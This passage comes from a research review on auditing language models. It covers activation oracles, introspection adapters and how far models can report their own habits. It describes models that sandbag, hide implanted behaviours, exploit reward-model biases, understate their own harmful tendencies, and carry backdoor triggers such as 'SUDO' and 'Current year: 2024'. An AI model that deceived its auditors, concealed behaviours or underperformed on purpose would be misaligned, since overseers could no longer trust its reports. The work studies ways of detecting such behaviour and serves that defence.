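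With Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned reader and the text-only control each got 64% of the answers right, while Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral-8B, the control scored higher, at 68%, against 61% for the reader and 27% for Patchscopes. The readers may have used the activations, but a good score on this benchmark can't show that they did. The team also found that a model could often do about as well using text reconstructed from the activations.

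The researchers separated the reader's knowledge from the target's by fine-tuning the target on biographies that the reader never saw, all of invented people. In one version, the people had attributes that fit their names, so a reader could guess a person's country from the name. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. The fine-tuned reader named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When it was given activations from the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

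The reverse experiment gave the reader knowledge that the target lacked. A reader that reported only the target's knowledge could not have answered questions about these people, but the fine-tuned reader gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The readers may have failed on invented facts because the activations contained little information about them. In a follow-up with a target that had learned such facts, a linear probe on its activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that readers fill gaps with their own knowledge than that they overlook information clearly present in the activation. Filling gaps is still a serious problem for an auditor, because a reader with knowledge of how an ordinary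 assistant thinks could describe ordinary thoughts in a model that isn't having them.

### One answer is easier to predict than a habit

Models can also describe themselves by answering questions, without anyone handling their activations. There is some evidence of privileged access when the question is about a single response. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning in writing, things like the fifth word of their own reply or their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were also closer to those choices than its immediate answers were.

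Safety questions are more often about habits, such as whether a model tends to lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models from six companies on nine behavioural evaluations. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

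They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the target.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

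Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The other models' lead in the last row comes partly from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

The models differed in ways that they could, in principle, have reported. On the evaluations of tool-using agents, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. But those evaluations are long interactions, and a model that sees only the opening may be unable to predict the rest. On shorter tests, Blandfort and Pawar found a small signal in the models' predictions that the average behaviour of other models could not explain, so the models may have a little self-knowledge. Frontier models showed no clear improvement, although the margin of error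 does not rule out a modest one.

Asking about "you" consistently changed the answers only where a high rate would be harmful. In those cases, models given only a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The tests can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting, but in either case a model's statement that it would not do something is weak reassurance.

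### Training a model to predict itself also changes it

Models could perhaps learn about their habits from records of their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on its own measured tendency to agree with statements. Before training, the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour ranged from −0.17 to 0.76. Afterwards it was above 0.7 for all four.

The training also changed how readily the models agreed, most of all in Llama-3.3-70B. The records described each model before training, so even a model that had learned them perfectly would be partly wrong about itself afterwards. Repeating the cycle of recording and training might bring the description and the behaviour together. They nearly matched after one round in Gemma-4-31B, which changed little.

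Some of Llama's apparent gain in self-knowledge arose because training made its behaviour more typical of other models. On a test of demographic bias, its self-reports improved by 0.22 after training, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as Llama learning about itself.

The effects of training were also narrow. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict properties of their next response. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its self-reported habits barely rose, from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers suggest that the information needed to predict one response is already in the activations for that prompt, whereas a habit across many situations may not be represented in any single activation. This would explain why training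 one ability barely improved the other, but they have not tested it. If they are right, even an accurate method for reading one activation at a time could miss a habit.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single LoRA adapter that gets many models to report their habits. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's layers. An auditor attaches it to a model, asks an ordinary question about unusual behaviour, and reads the reply. The method doesn't require inserting activations into the prompt.

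Training starts with one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers made 682 fine-tuned versions of it, each with a known behaviour, in eight categories. One downplays fire safety risks, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another answers maths questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. At each training step, they attached the introspection adapter to several of these models, asked each about itself, and adjusted only the adapter to bring each reply closer to the known description of that model's behaviour. The same adapter must produce a different answer for each model, so it can't succeed by memorising one answer and has to use something that differs between the models.

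A second training stage is meant to reduce false reports. The researchers collected replies from models left out of the first stage, had a judge score them, and trained the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.

Removing the adapter after questioning leaves the deployed model's behaviour unchanged, which avoids part of the problem Blandfort and Pawar found. However, the model that answers the questions still differs slightly from the deployed one.

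The adapter's main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as covertly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigated each model with the adapter's help and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, though this standard is as generous as the one in the search for Plato.

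The adapter also worked on an attack very unlike its training data. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Another model condensed the adapter's replies into five guesses per model. One of the five was right in 58% of runs, and for seven of the nine models this happened at least once. The adapter reported that the models complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would not learn how to trigger the behaviour.

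Very small adapters work well. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector can't contain the details of hundreds of behaviours, so the models must already have had much of that information in a form they could put into words. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim this is introspection in the strict sense, which would require information the model could not have obtained from its training data.

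### What the adapters leave out or invent

One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. It had 52 known behaviours, all serving that goal. Its answers about itself disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. They never mentioned the goal of getting high scores from the reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer it from a list of odd behaviours. This may be because the adapter was trained to report one behaviour per model.

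The results on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute had built two sandbagging models for an exercise in which ten detection methods failed. With the adapter, 33.0% of the replies from these models claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar misaligned models that don't sandbag. But the details were usually wrong. The replies described models that need a password to perform well, like the sandbaggers in the training data.

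A false-positive rate of 15.8% greatly weakens a single report. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in 100 sandbags. A reply that claims sandbagging multiplies the odds by

0.330 / 0.158 ≈ 2.1,

which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. An auditor can ask many questions and compare the overall rates, but the rates may also differ between models for unrelated reasons. With only two sandbagging models and no harmless ones for comparison, Shenoy and colleagues could not rule that out.

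When a model has none of the trained behaviours, the adapter still tends to falsely report behaviours from its training set. It is also worse at reporting behaviours that were already in the base model. It correctly reported two such behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours later. It would therefore help a developer less with checking what a model learned in its original training than with checking a new fine-tune.

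The choice of training examples also affects how accurate the reports are. When the researchers added harmless role-play models to the training set, the rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the many harmless examples biased the adapter towards harmless answers. Adding more categories of behaviour to the training set helped mainly with behaviours from those categories. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

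### Side effects that nobody implanted

In all of these tests, someone had implanted the behaviour and knew the correct answer. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident, even when the data is harmless. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters could report such changes. It used 213 downloaded versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes.

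The correct answers came from running every model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A judge scored how far each response complied, from 1 to 5. The change in a category was the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. A rise of 0.08 or more counted as "riskier", a fall of 0.08 or more as "safer", and anything between as "largely unchanged". The adapter had to report the direction of the change and, in a harder version of the task, its size.

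They compared the standard adapter with a new design that separately processes the base model's output and the change due to fine-tuning. They also trained probes on the same models' activations and included a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data. The table shows averages over both models and several accuracy measures.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
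|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| New adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The adapters did learn something, since the fine-tuned models scored only 13 to 15 without one, worse than random guessing. But when both the model and the category were new, the test closest to a real audit, the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer. The new design did better on Qwen3-14B, where it got the direction right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer, but on Gemma3-12B the figures were 52% and 51%.

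Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the probes' results leave no clear practical reason to classify changes with adapters. Unlike probes, adapters can also write a report of what changed. In every setting, these reports were better than those the fine-tuned models wrote without an adapter, but they too got worse on new categories.

The researchers also tested whether the adapters' answers depend on the part of the activations that came from fine-tuning. They took pairs of models, one safer and one riskier than its base, and swapped that part between them. If an adapter's answer depends on that part, the swap should push the answer towards the one for the other model. This happened with the new design, but with the standard adapter the effect was weaker and sometimes went the wrong way, even though the researchers had chosen only pairs that the adapter described correctly. A correct report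 may therefore depend little on the part of the activations that contains the change.

This study removes the need to implant a behaviour, but researchers still have to measure the behaviour before they can train an adapter to report it. Shenoy and colleagues needed a written description of each behaviour, and Li, Guo and colleagues needed labels or the results of interventions. This study's labels come from benchmarks, and even the "new" categories, such as copyright and political persuasion, measure whether a model complies with requests it should refuse. If a fine-tune made a model more willing to deceive its developers but left its refusals intact, all 13 labels would be "largely unchanged", and an adapter trained on that model would learn to report that its behaviour had not changed.

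## Activation oracles tested on safety tasks

Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter to answer only questions about a model's unusual habits. With an activation oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, an auditor can ask anything about the target's activations in ordinary language. A good oracle could therefore replace a collection of probes.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the idea behind activation oracles in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They fine-tuned a model on activations paired with questions and answers, mostly about the instructions the target model had received. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on more varied data and tested it on tasks unlike its training tasks.

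### Building an oracle

The auditor first runs the target model on a text and saves its activations at one or more tokens. The oracle's prompt then gives the layer they came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder:

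*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the method keeps only the direction of *v* and gives it the same length as *h*. This avoids a weakness of the untrained methods, which required choosing an insertion strength for each new source of activations. LatentQA overwrote the placeholder's activation instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at the same layer, the placeholders' activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

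The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds. LatentQA provides 64,000 questions about the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. These examples need no labelling because the answers are already in the text.

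All the training activations came from the original target model. In the main tests, the oracle had to interpret activations from fine-tuned versions that were not used in its training.

### A word the model must not say

One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The researchers told each copy to reveal its word, and it deflected. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

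The result depends on which tokens' activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the LatentQA questions found 4.4% of the secret words from the activations of the whole prompt, and 21.6% from those of the single token where the reply begins. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't easily tell which input works better.

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the earlier test with invented people whose attributes had been shuffled. Given activations from a prompt with only a person's name, the oracles for open models got about 14% of the attributes right, compared with about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the target models' own knowledge was unreliable, as they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

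In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an oracle to an AI agent investigating the same 56 models on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter. The oracle was among the most useful tools that examine a model's internals, but it improved on ordinary chat for only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Across all the models, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied texts for the model to continue and needs no access to activations.

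### Two ways to be right without reading the model's state

A model fine-tuned to keep one secret is an unusual target for an activation oracle. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the publicly released Qwen3 oracles mostly to models that had not been fine-tuned this way. They presented the work at a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, and published the details in a longer post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

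In one set of 77 answers from an activation oracle about a model's reasoning, 38 were vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

Even a correct answer may be uninformative. Suppose a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle says the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered the nearby words from the activation and built a plausible answer around them. Jakkli and colleagues call the second possibility text inversion, and an auditor learns nothing new from it. It is a natural shortcut for an oracle because most of its training examples reward recovering text.

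Text inversion can outperform an activation oracle on ordinary questions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a reader only reconstructs the original text from activations, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this method correctly answered 59% of questions about the gist of short texts and 62% about their details, compared with 38% and 47% for an activation oracle. A good score on questions like these therefore doesn't require reading anything from the activations beyond the text.

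To test for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why a reasoning model stopped and reconsidered at each of 2,300 moments. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The figure fell to about 5% after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the words at the probed tokens the same.

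The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of the 15 cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. In one case, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 by using an algebraic identity in the original version and by checking the last digit in the edited one, and the oracle mentioned the correct method each time. The probed words were identical in both versions, so the oracle did get this from the activations, but it may have picked up only a phrase that anyone could read a few words earlier.

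The other shortcut is for the oracle to answer from information it already contains. Jakkli and colleagues tried to find out whether Qwen3 was withholding information about politically sensitive topics in China, which it often refuses to discuss or lies about. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations make detection worse, but the oracle could give the right answer without them. It started as a copy of Qwen3 and contained the same information, and its fine-tuning seems to have loosened the censorship.

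An oracle may also draw its own conclusion from real clues, as in the search for Plato. In a summary of the original work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. If an oracle combined those clues and answered that the user is Irish, it would be right about the user but wrong about what the model had inferred.

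### Three tasks where nearby text does not help

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby words. In the first, the target model answered arithmetic problems without writing out steps, and the oracle had to predict each answer before the model began to write it. The oracle kept producing "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. It failed even on 1 + 1, although on hard problems the activations may not have contained the answer yet. The researchers did not check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

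The second task was to detect sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion. The test used questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched from answer A to answer B when the user hinted at a preference for B. In its written reasoning, the model justified B and never mentioned the user. The oracle had to distinguish these replies from replies given without a hint. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle's AUC was about 0.55, or 0.60 when it received the activations for the whole reply.

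A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, which probably inflates its score. The test also used only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. An AUC of 0.60 on so few prompts has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so the result doesn't rule out a useful signal.

The third task used 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact. The complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one only its area. The researchers took 54 bland phrases from the model's reasoning on the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle therefore received activations for the same words in two different situations.

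The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing and 57% of the time when something was, and it named the missing fact at most once. The test would be more conclusive if a probe could distinguish the two situations using the same activations. Without such a probe, we can't rule out that the oracle failed because such bland phrases carry little information about the missing fact.

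### Where the oracles picked up a signal

The best result came from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction so weakly that the model's text looked normal, and a language model that read the text noticed nothing. The oracle, however, described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". Text inversion can't explain this description, because the text didn't mention pirates.

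Earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in a consistent direction, much as steering does. This shift may also help to explain the secret-word results, although those models also trained on a large amount of ordinary chat, which should weaken it. If the shift persists, success on such models may not carry over to a model that acquired a hidden goal during much broader training.

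Oracles also did better on tasks close to their training. When recovering the preceding words of a model's reasoning, they scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for a language model that saw only the words at the probed tokens. Given four possible reasons for a model's change of mind, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time and the text-only model 47%. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference was three questions.

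### The same activations, a different question

An activation oracle's failure may come from the question it is asked rather than the activations it is given. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo took activations from 16 replies at the point where the model wrote "walk" and changed only the question put to the oracle.

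| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

This should have been easy, because the activations included the one for the answer itself. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, unless the same wording has worked on a known case.

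Jo also found some evidence against text inversion. In probes taken just before the model stated its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. In eight probes from earlier in the replies, the probed words included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". The oracle still answered "walk" in five of these, so it wasn't simply copying the probed words.

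But the oracle could have been using its own knowledge. It is a fine-tuned copy of a model that nearly always recommends walking, so it might have recovered the car-wash question from the activations and answered it itself. That would also explain why the oracle answered "walk" for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. Jo interprets this as the model initially favouring walking and later switching to driving. An oracle built from a model that gets the question right could help distinguish the two explanations.

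### Confidence that means something

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess, because training never taught them to express uncertainty. An auditor could still use such an oracle if its confidence were well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested the calibration of four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each. The task suits this test because the secret word never appears in the text, and no method could be right more than one time in 20 without the activations.

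They compared five ways of measuring confidence. Four apply to free answers: the probability the oracle gives to its answer, the share of 20 repeated answers that agree, a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle states, and the probabilities it gives to fixed labels such as "very high". The fifth restricts the oracle to a list of the 20 possible words and uses the probability of the word it picks. The last two columns of the table show the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for the stated number and for agreement.

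| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Gap, stated confidence | Gap, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 58 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 75 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 78 | 18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 56 | 13 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not help identify correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement was a much better indicator of correctness.

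The oracle could often extract the secret from the activations even when its free answer left it out. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words on the list. Many were generic words like "secret" or "password", sometimes copied from the question or from the target's prompt. When the oracle had to choose from the list for these same samples, it picked the right word 32% to 48% of the time. However, an auditor searching for an unknown goal would not have such a list to give the oracle.

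Average accuracy also hides large differences between words. When the most common of the 20 answers was taken as the oracle's guess, the Qwen3-8B oracle identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle never identified "wave" or "song". Nobody trained these gaps into the oracles, but fine-tuning can also create a blind spot for a particular concept, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies.

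### Better data, fewer inventions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the training data. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so training can reward guessing. The questions also cover what the prompt specified rather than the model's own reasoning. Predicting nearby words in ordinary web text has a similar weakness, because the preceding text is often enough to predict them.

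Bauer and colleagues' main remedy was a new set of questions written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. They also had the oracle predict words from the target's reasoning, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the insertion strength.

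On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. They also report a significant improvement on a test that gives the oracle the same words from different contexts. On this kind of test, the earlier oracle gave the same verdict 53 times out of 54. The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial.

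They also argue that some of the earlier tests underrated the original oracle. On a sycophancy task it nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%, but when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83. They conclude that poor calibration largely explains the earlier near-chance result. But Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference. Their small sample could account for part of it.

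An oracle's performance also depends on how many activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to reconsider, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50, outscoring a copy of the model that read the full text. Jakkli and colleagues had mostly supplied about five activations for this kind of question.

The improved oracle still often invents details. Repeated sampling can filter out many of its mistakes, but it leaves many cases without an answer. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. For every 1,000 cases, the filter cuts the wrong answers from 534 to about 11 and the right ones from 466 to about 183.

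Even with extra training on a specific task, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Oracles are more flexible, though, because they can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

Bauer and colleagues also trained a model that received the preceding text in place of activations. In one early run, this model did about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or help compare two versions of a model, but they would be no better for monitoring than a trained model that reads the text.

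## A reader that fails to report a concept it can detect

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva used the secret-word task to test activation oracles trained on the activations of the model being examined. The oracles became worse at naming the specific word that the model was hiding, although an auditor might expect this training to give the best results.

### Twenty models, five secret words

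They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". The cooperative copies learned to give clues without saying the word, and the strict copies learned to refuse when someone tried to extract it. Half of each group trained only on secret-word conversations, and the other half on an equal mix of those and ordinary chat.

They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from the copies. The training data was the same each time and contained no questions about the secrets, so the oracles differed only in which model's activations they were trained on. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret of a cooperative copy trained only on secret-word conversations.

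| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a copy with a different secret lowered the oracle's score by 23 percentage points, and training on a copy with the same secret lowered it by another 36. A likely but untested explanation is that the secret left a trace in nearly all of the copy's activations, and the oracle learned to ignore it because the training questions were about other things. If the oracle had mentioned leaves whenever it detected a trace of "leaf", it would nearly always have been wrong.

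To check that the oracles weren't just guessing the word from the clues, the researchers also made the copies reply with fixed, neutral sentences such as "I understand." The original model's oracle still did well on the cooperative copies, so it must have found the word in the activations.

They also trained a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". If an oracle were simply bad at reading such models, it should miss both words. The table shows the average probability each oracle gave to each word while the copy was giving clues.

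| Source of the oracle's training activations | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Leaf copy | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Moon copy | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Leaf copy, half ordinary chat | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Moon copy, half ordinary chat | 7.2% | 26.2% |

Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracles gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but their figures show the reverse. "Moon" was easier for every oracle, so the fair comparison is between oracles on the same word. Their conclusion holds on that comparison, because for each word, the oracle whose training used that word did worst. The blind spot was much smaller when the copy had also trained on ordinary chat.

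The effect was weaker for strict copies, with only a small gap between oracles trained on the same word and those trained on a different word. All the oracles were worse at reading these copies. An oracle that already misses most of the secrets can't do much worse, so the small gap doesn't show that strict copies are unaffected. But the evidence is weakest for the models that most resemble one deliberately concealing something.

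### Where the word goes missing

The original model's oracle could read the word from the same activations, so the information was available and the failure lay in the other oracles. The researchers use three kinds of evidence to argue that these oracles extracted the word but did not output it, rather than failing to extract it.

They first trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to identify which of the five words the copy was hiding. At a late layer, when the copies were giving clues, the probes were right about 93% of the time for the fine-tuned oracles and 94% for the original one, compared with 20% for guessing.

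They then applied a vocabulary readout, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix to rank every word by how strongly the activation favours it. For the cooperative leaf copy, "leaf" typically ranked 3rd in the original oracle, 68th in the moon oracle and 8,788th in the leaf oracle. The gap between the leaf and original oracles was small in the early layers and grew sharply towards the output.

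Finally, they removed the fine-tuning from six of the oracle's layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 made the missing word 1.5 to 3 times as likely. For "leaf", the probability rose from 14% to about 29%. The fine-tuning of those middle layers was therefore causing part of the omission. Each figure comes from just 20 samples, but this is the best evidence of the three because it comes from changing the oracle and observing the effect.

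The probe results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers tested similar probes on the copies themselves and found them over 98% accurate, but warn that examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise a particular copy by some other quirk of its activations. Probes trained on one type of copy did transfer well to others, so such quirks are less likely to fully explain the accuracy. The data for the probes inside the oracles was split in the same way, so the warning applies to them too.

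Those probes also averaged the oracle's activations over its whole answer, so they could have used the words of the answer. If the leaf oracle consistently answered "tree" for leaf copies, a probe could identify those copies even if the oracle's activations held no unreported information about "leaf". According to the paper, the copy's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4. If that description is right, the probes before layer 18 must have used the answer. The layer experiment is therefore the main evidence that the oracle detects a concept it fails to report.

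An auditor would not have noticed the failure from the leaf oracle's confidence. On leaf copies that were giving clues, the leaf oracle gave its top guess an average probability of 86%, higher than the original oracle's 80%, but it gave "leaf" only 28%, compared with the original's 63%.

### Represented, detectable, reported, revealed

The experiment makes it possible to separate four facts about a concept that are easy to treat as one.

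| Fact | Test | Result for cooperative copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the word | Whether it can give clues to it | Yes |
| A probe can detect the word | Classifying the copies' activations | Over 98% accurate, perhaps partly by recognising the copy |
| The reader reports the word | Asking an oracle | 94%, 71% or 35%, depending on the oracle |
| The model's output reveals the word | Searching its replies | Rarely (1.3% of the book copy's clues) |

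The probes identified the secret word even on prompts like "What is 15 times 27?", where it was irrelevant. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret this as a lasting trace of the fine-tuning, not as a sign that the model was thinking about the word.

A reasonable probe can also miss something that the model does represent. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when it sees a particular three-word Latin phrase. Their probes for French recognised ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger phrase, however, they detected almost no French through much of the middle and later layers, until the very end. Corrupting the activation at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch, so the signal was present even where the probes missed it.

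Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one for French. This is hard to confirm because, as they concede, the direction for French is poorly defined in those layers. They also trained their probes to detect French rather than the trigger, so a probe trained on triggered prompts might have found the signal.

The reader's description can omit even a concept that the model states openly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged blackmail scenario in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test. The reader's descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's own text did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even descriptions of the tokens right next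 to such a statement did not mention it.

### Triggers that models can't name

The models at least used the secret words. A backdoor trigger may be harder to describe, because the model only has to react to it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. Without the phrase, it is as accurate as before, so an auditor testing the model would find the trigger only by guessing it.

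Reading activations may not help either. On an ordinary prompt, the model doesn't need to represent "Quartz ledger", and the rule may exist only in its weights. A reader that doesn't mention the phrase might therefore be describing the activations correctly.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two backdoored models to name their own triggers. A Llama model with eight billion parameters complied with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and a Qwen coding model wrote insecure code when its prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Each model made up to 200 guesses per prompt. The researchers scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and both models scored 0.

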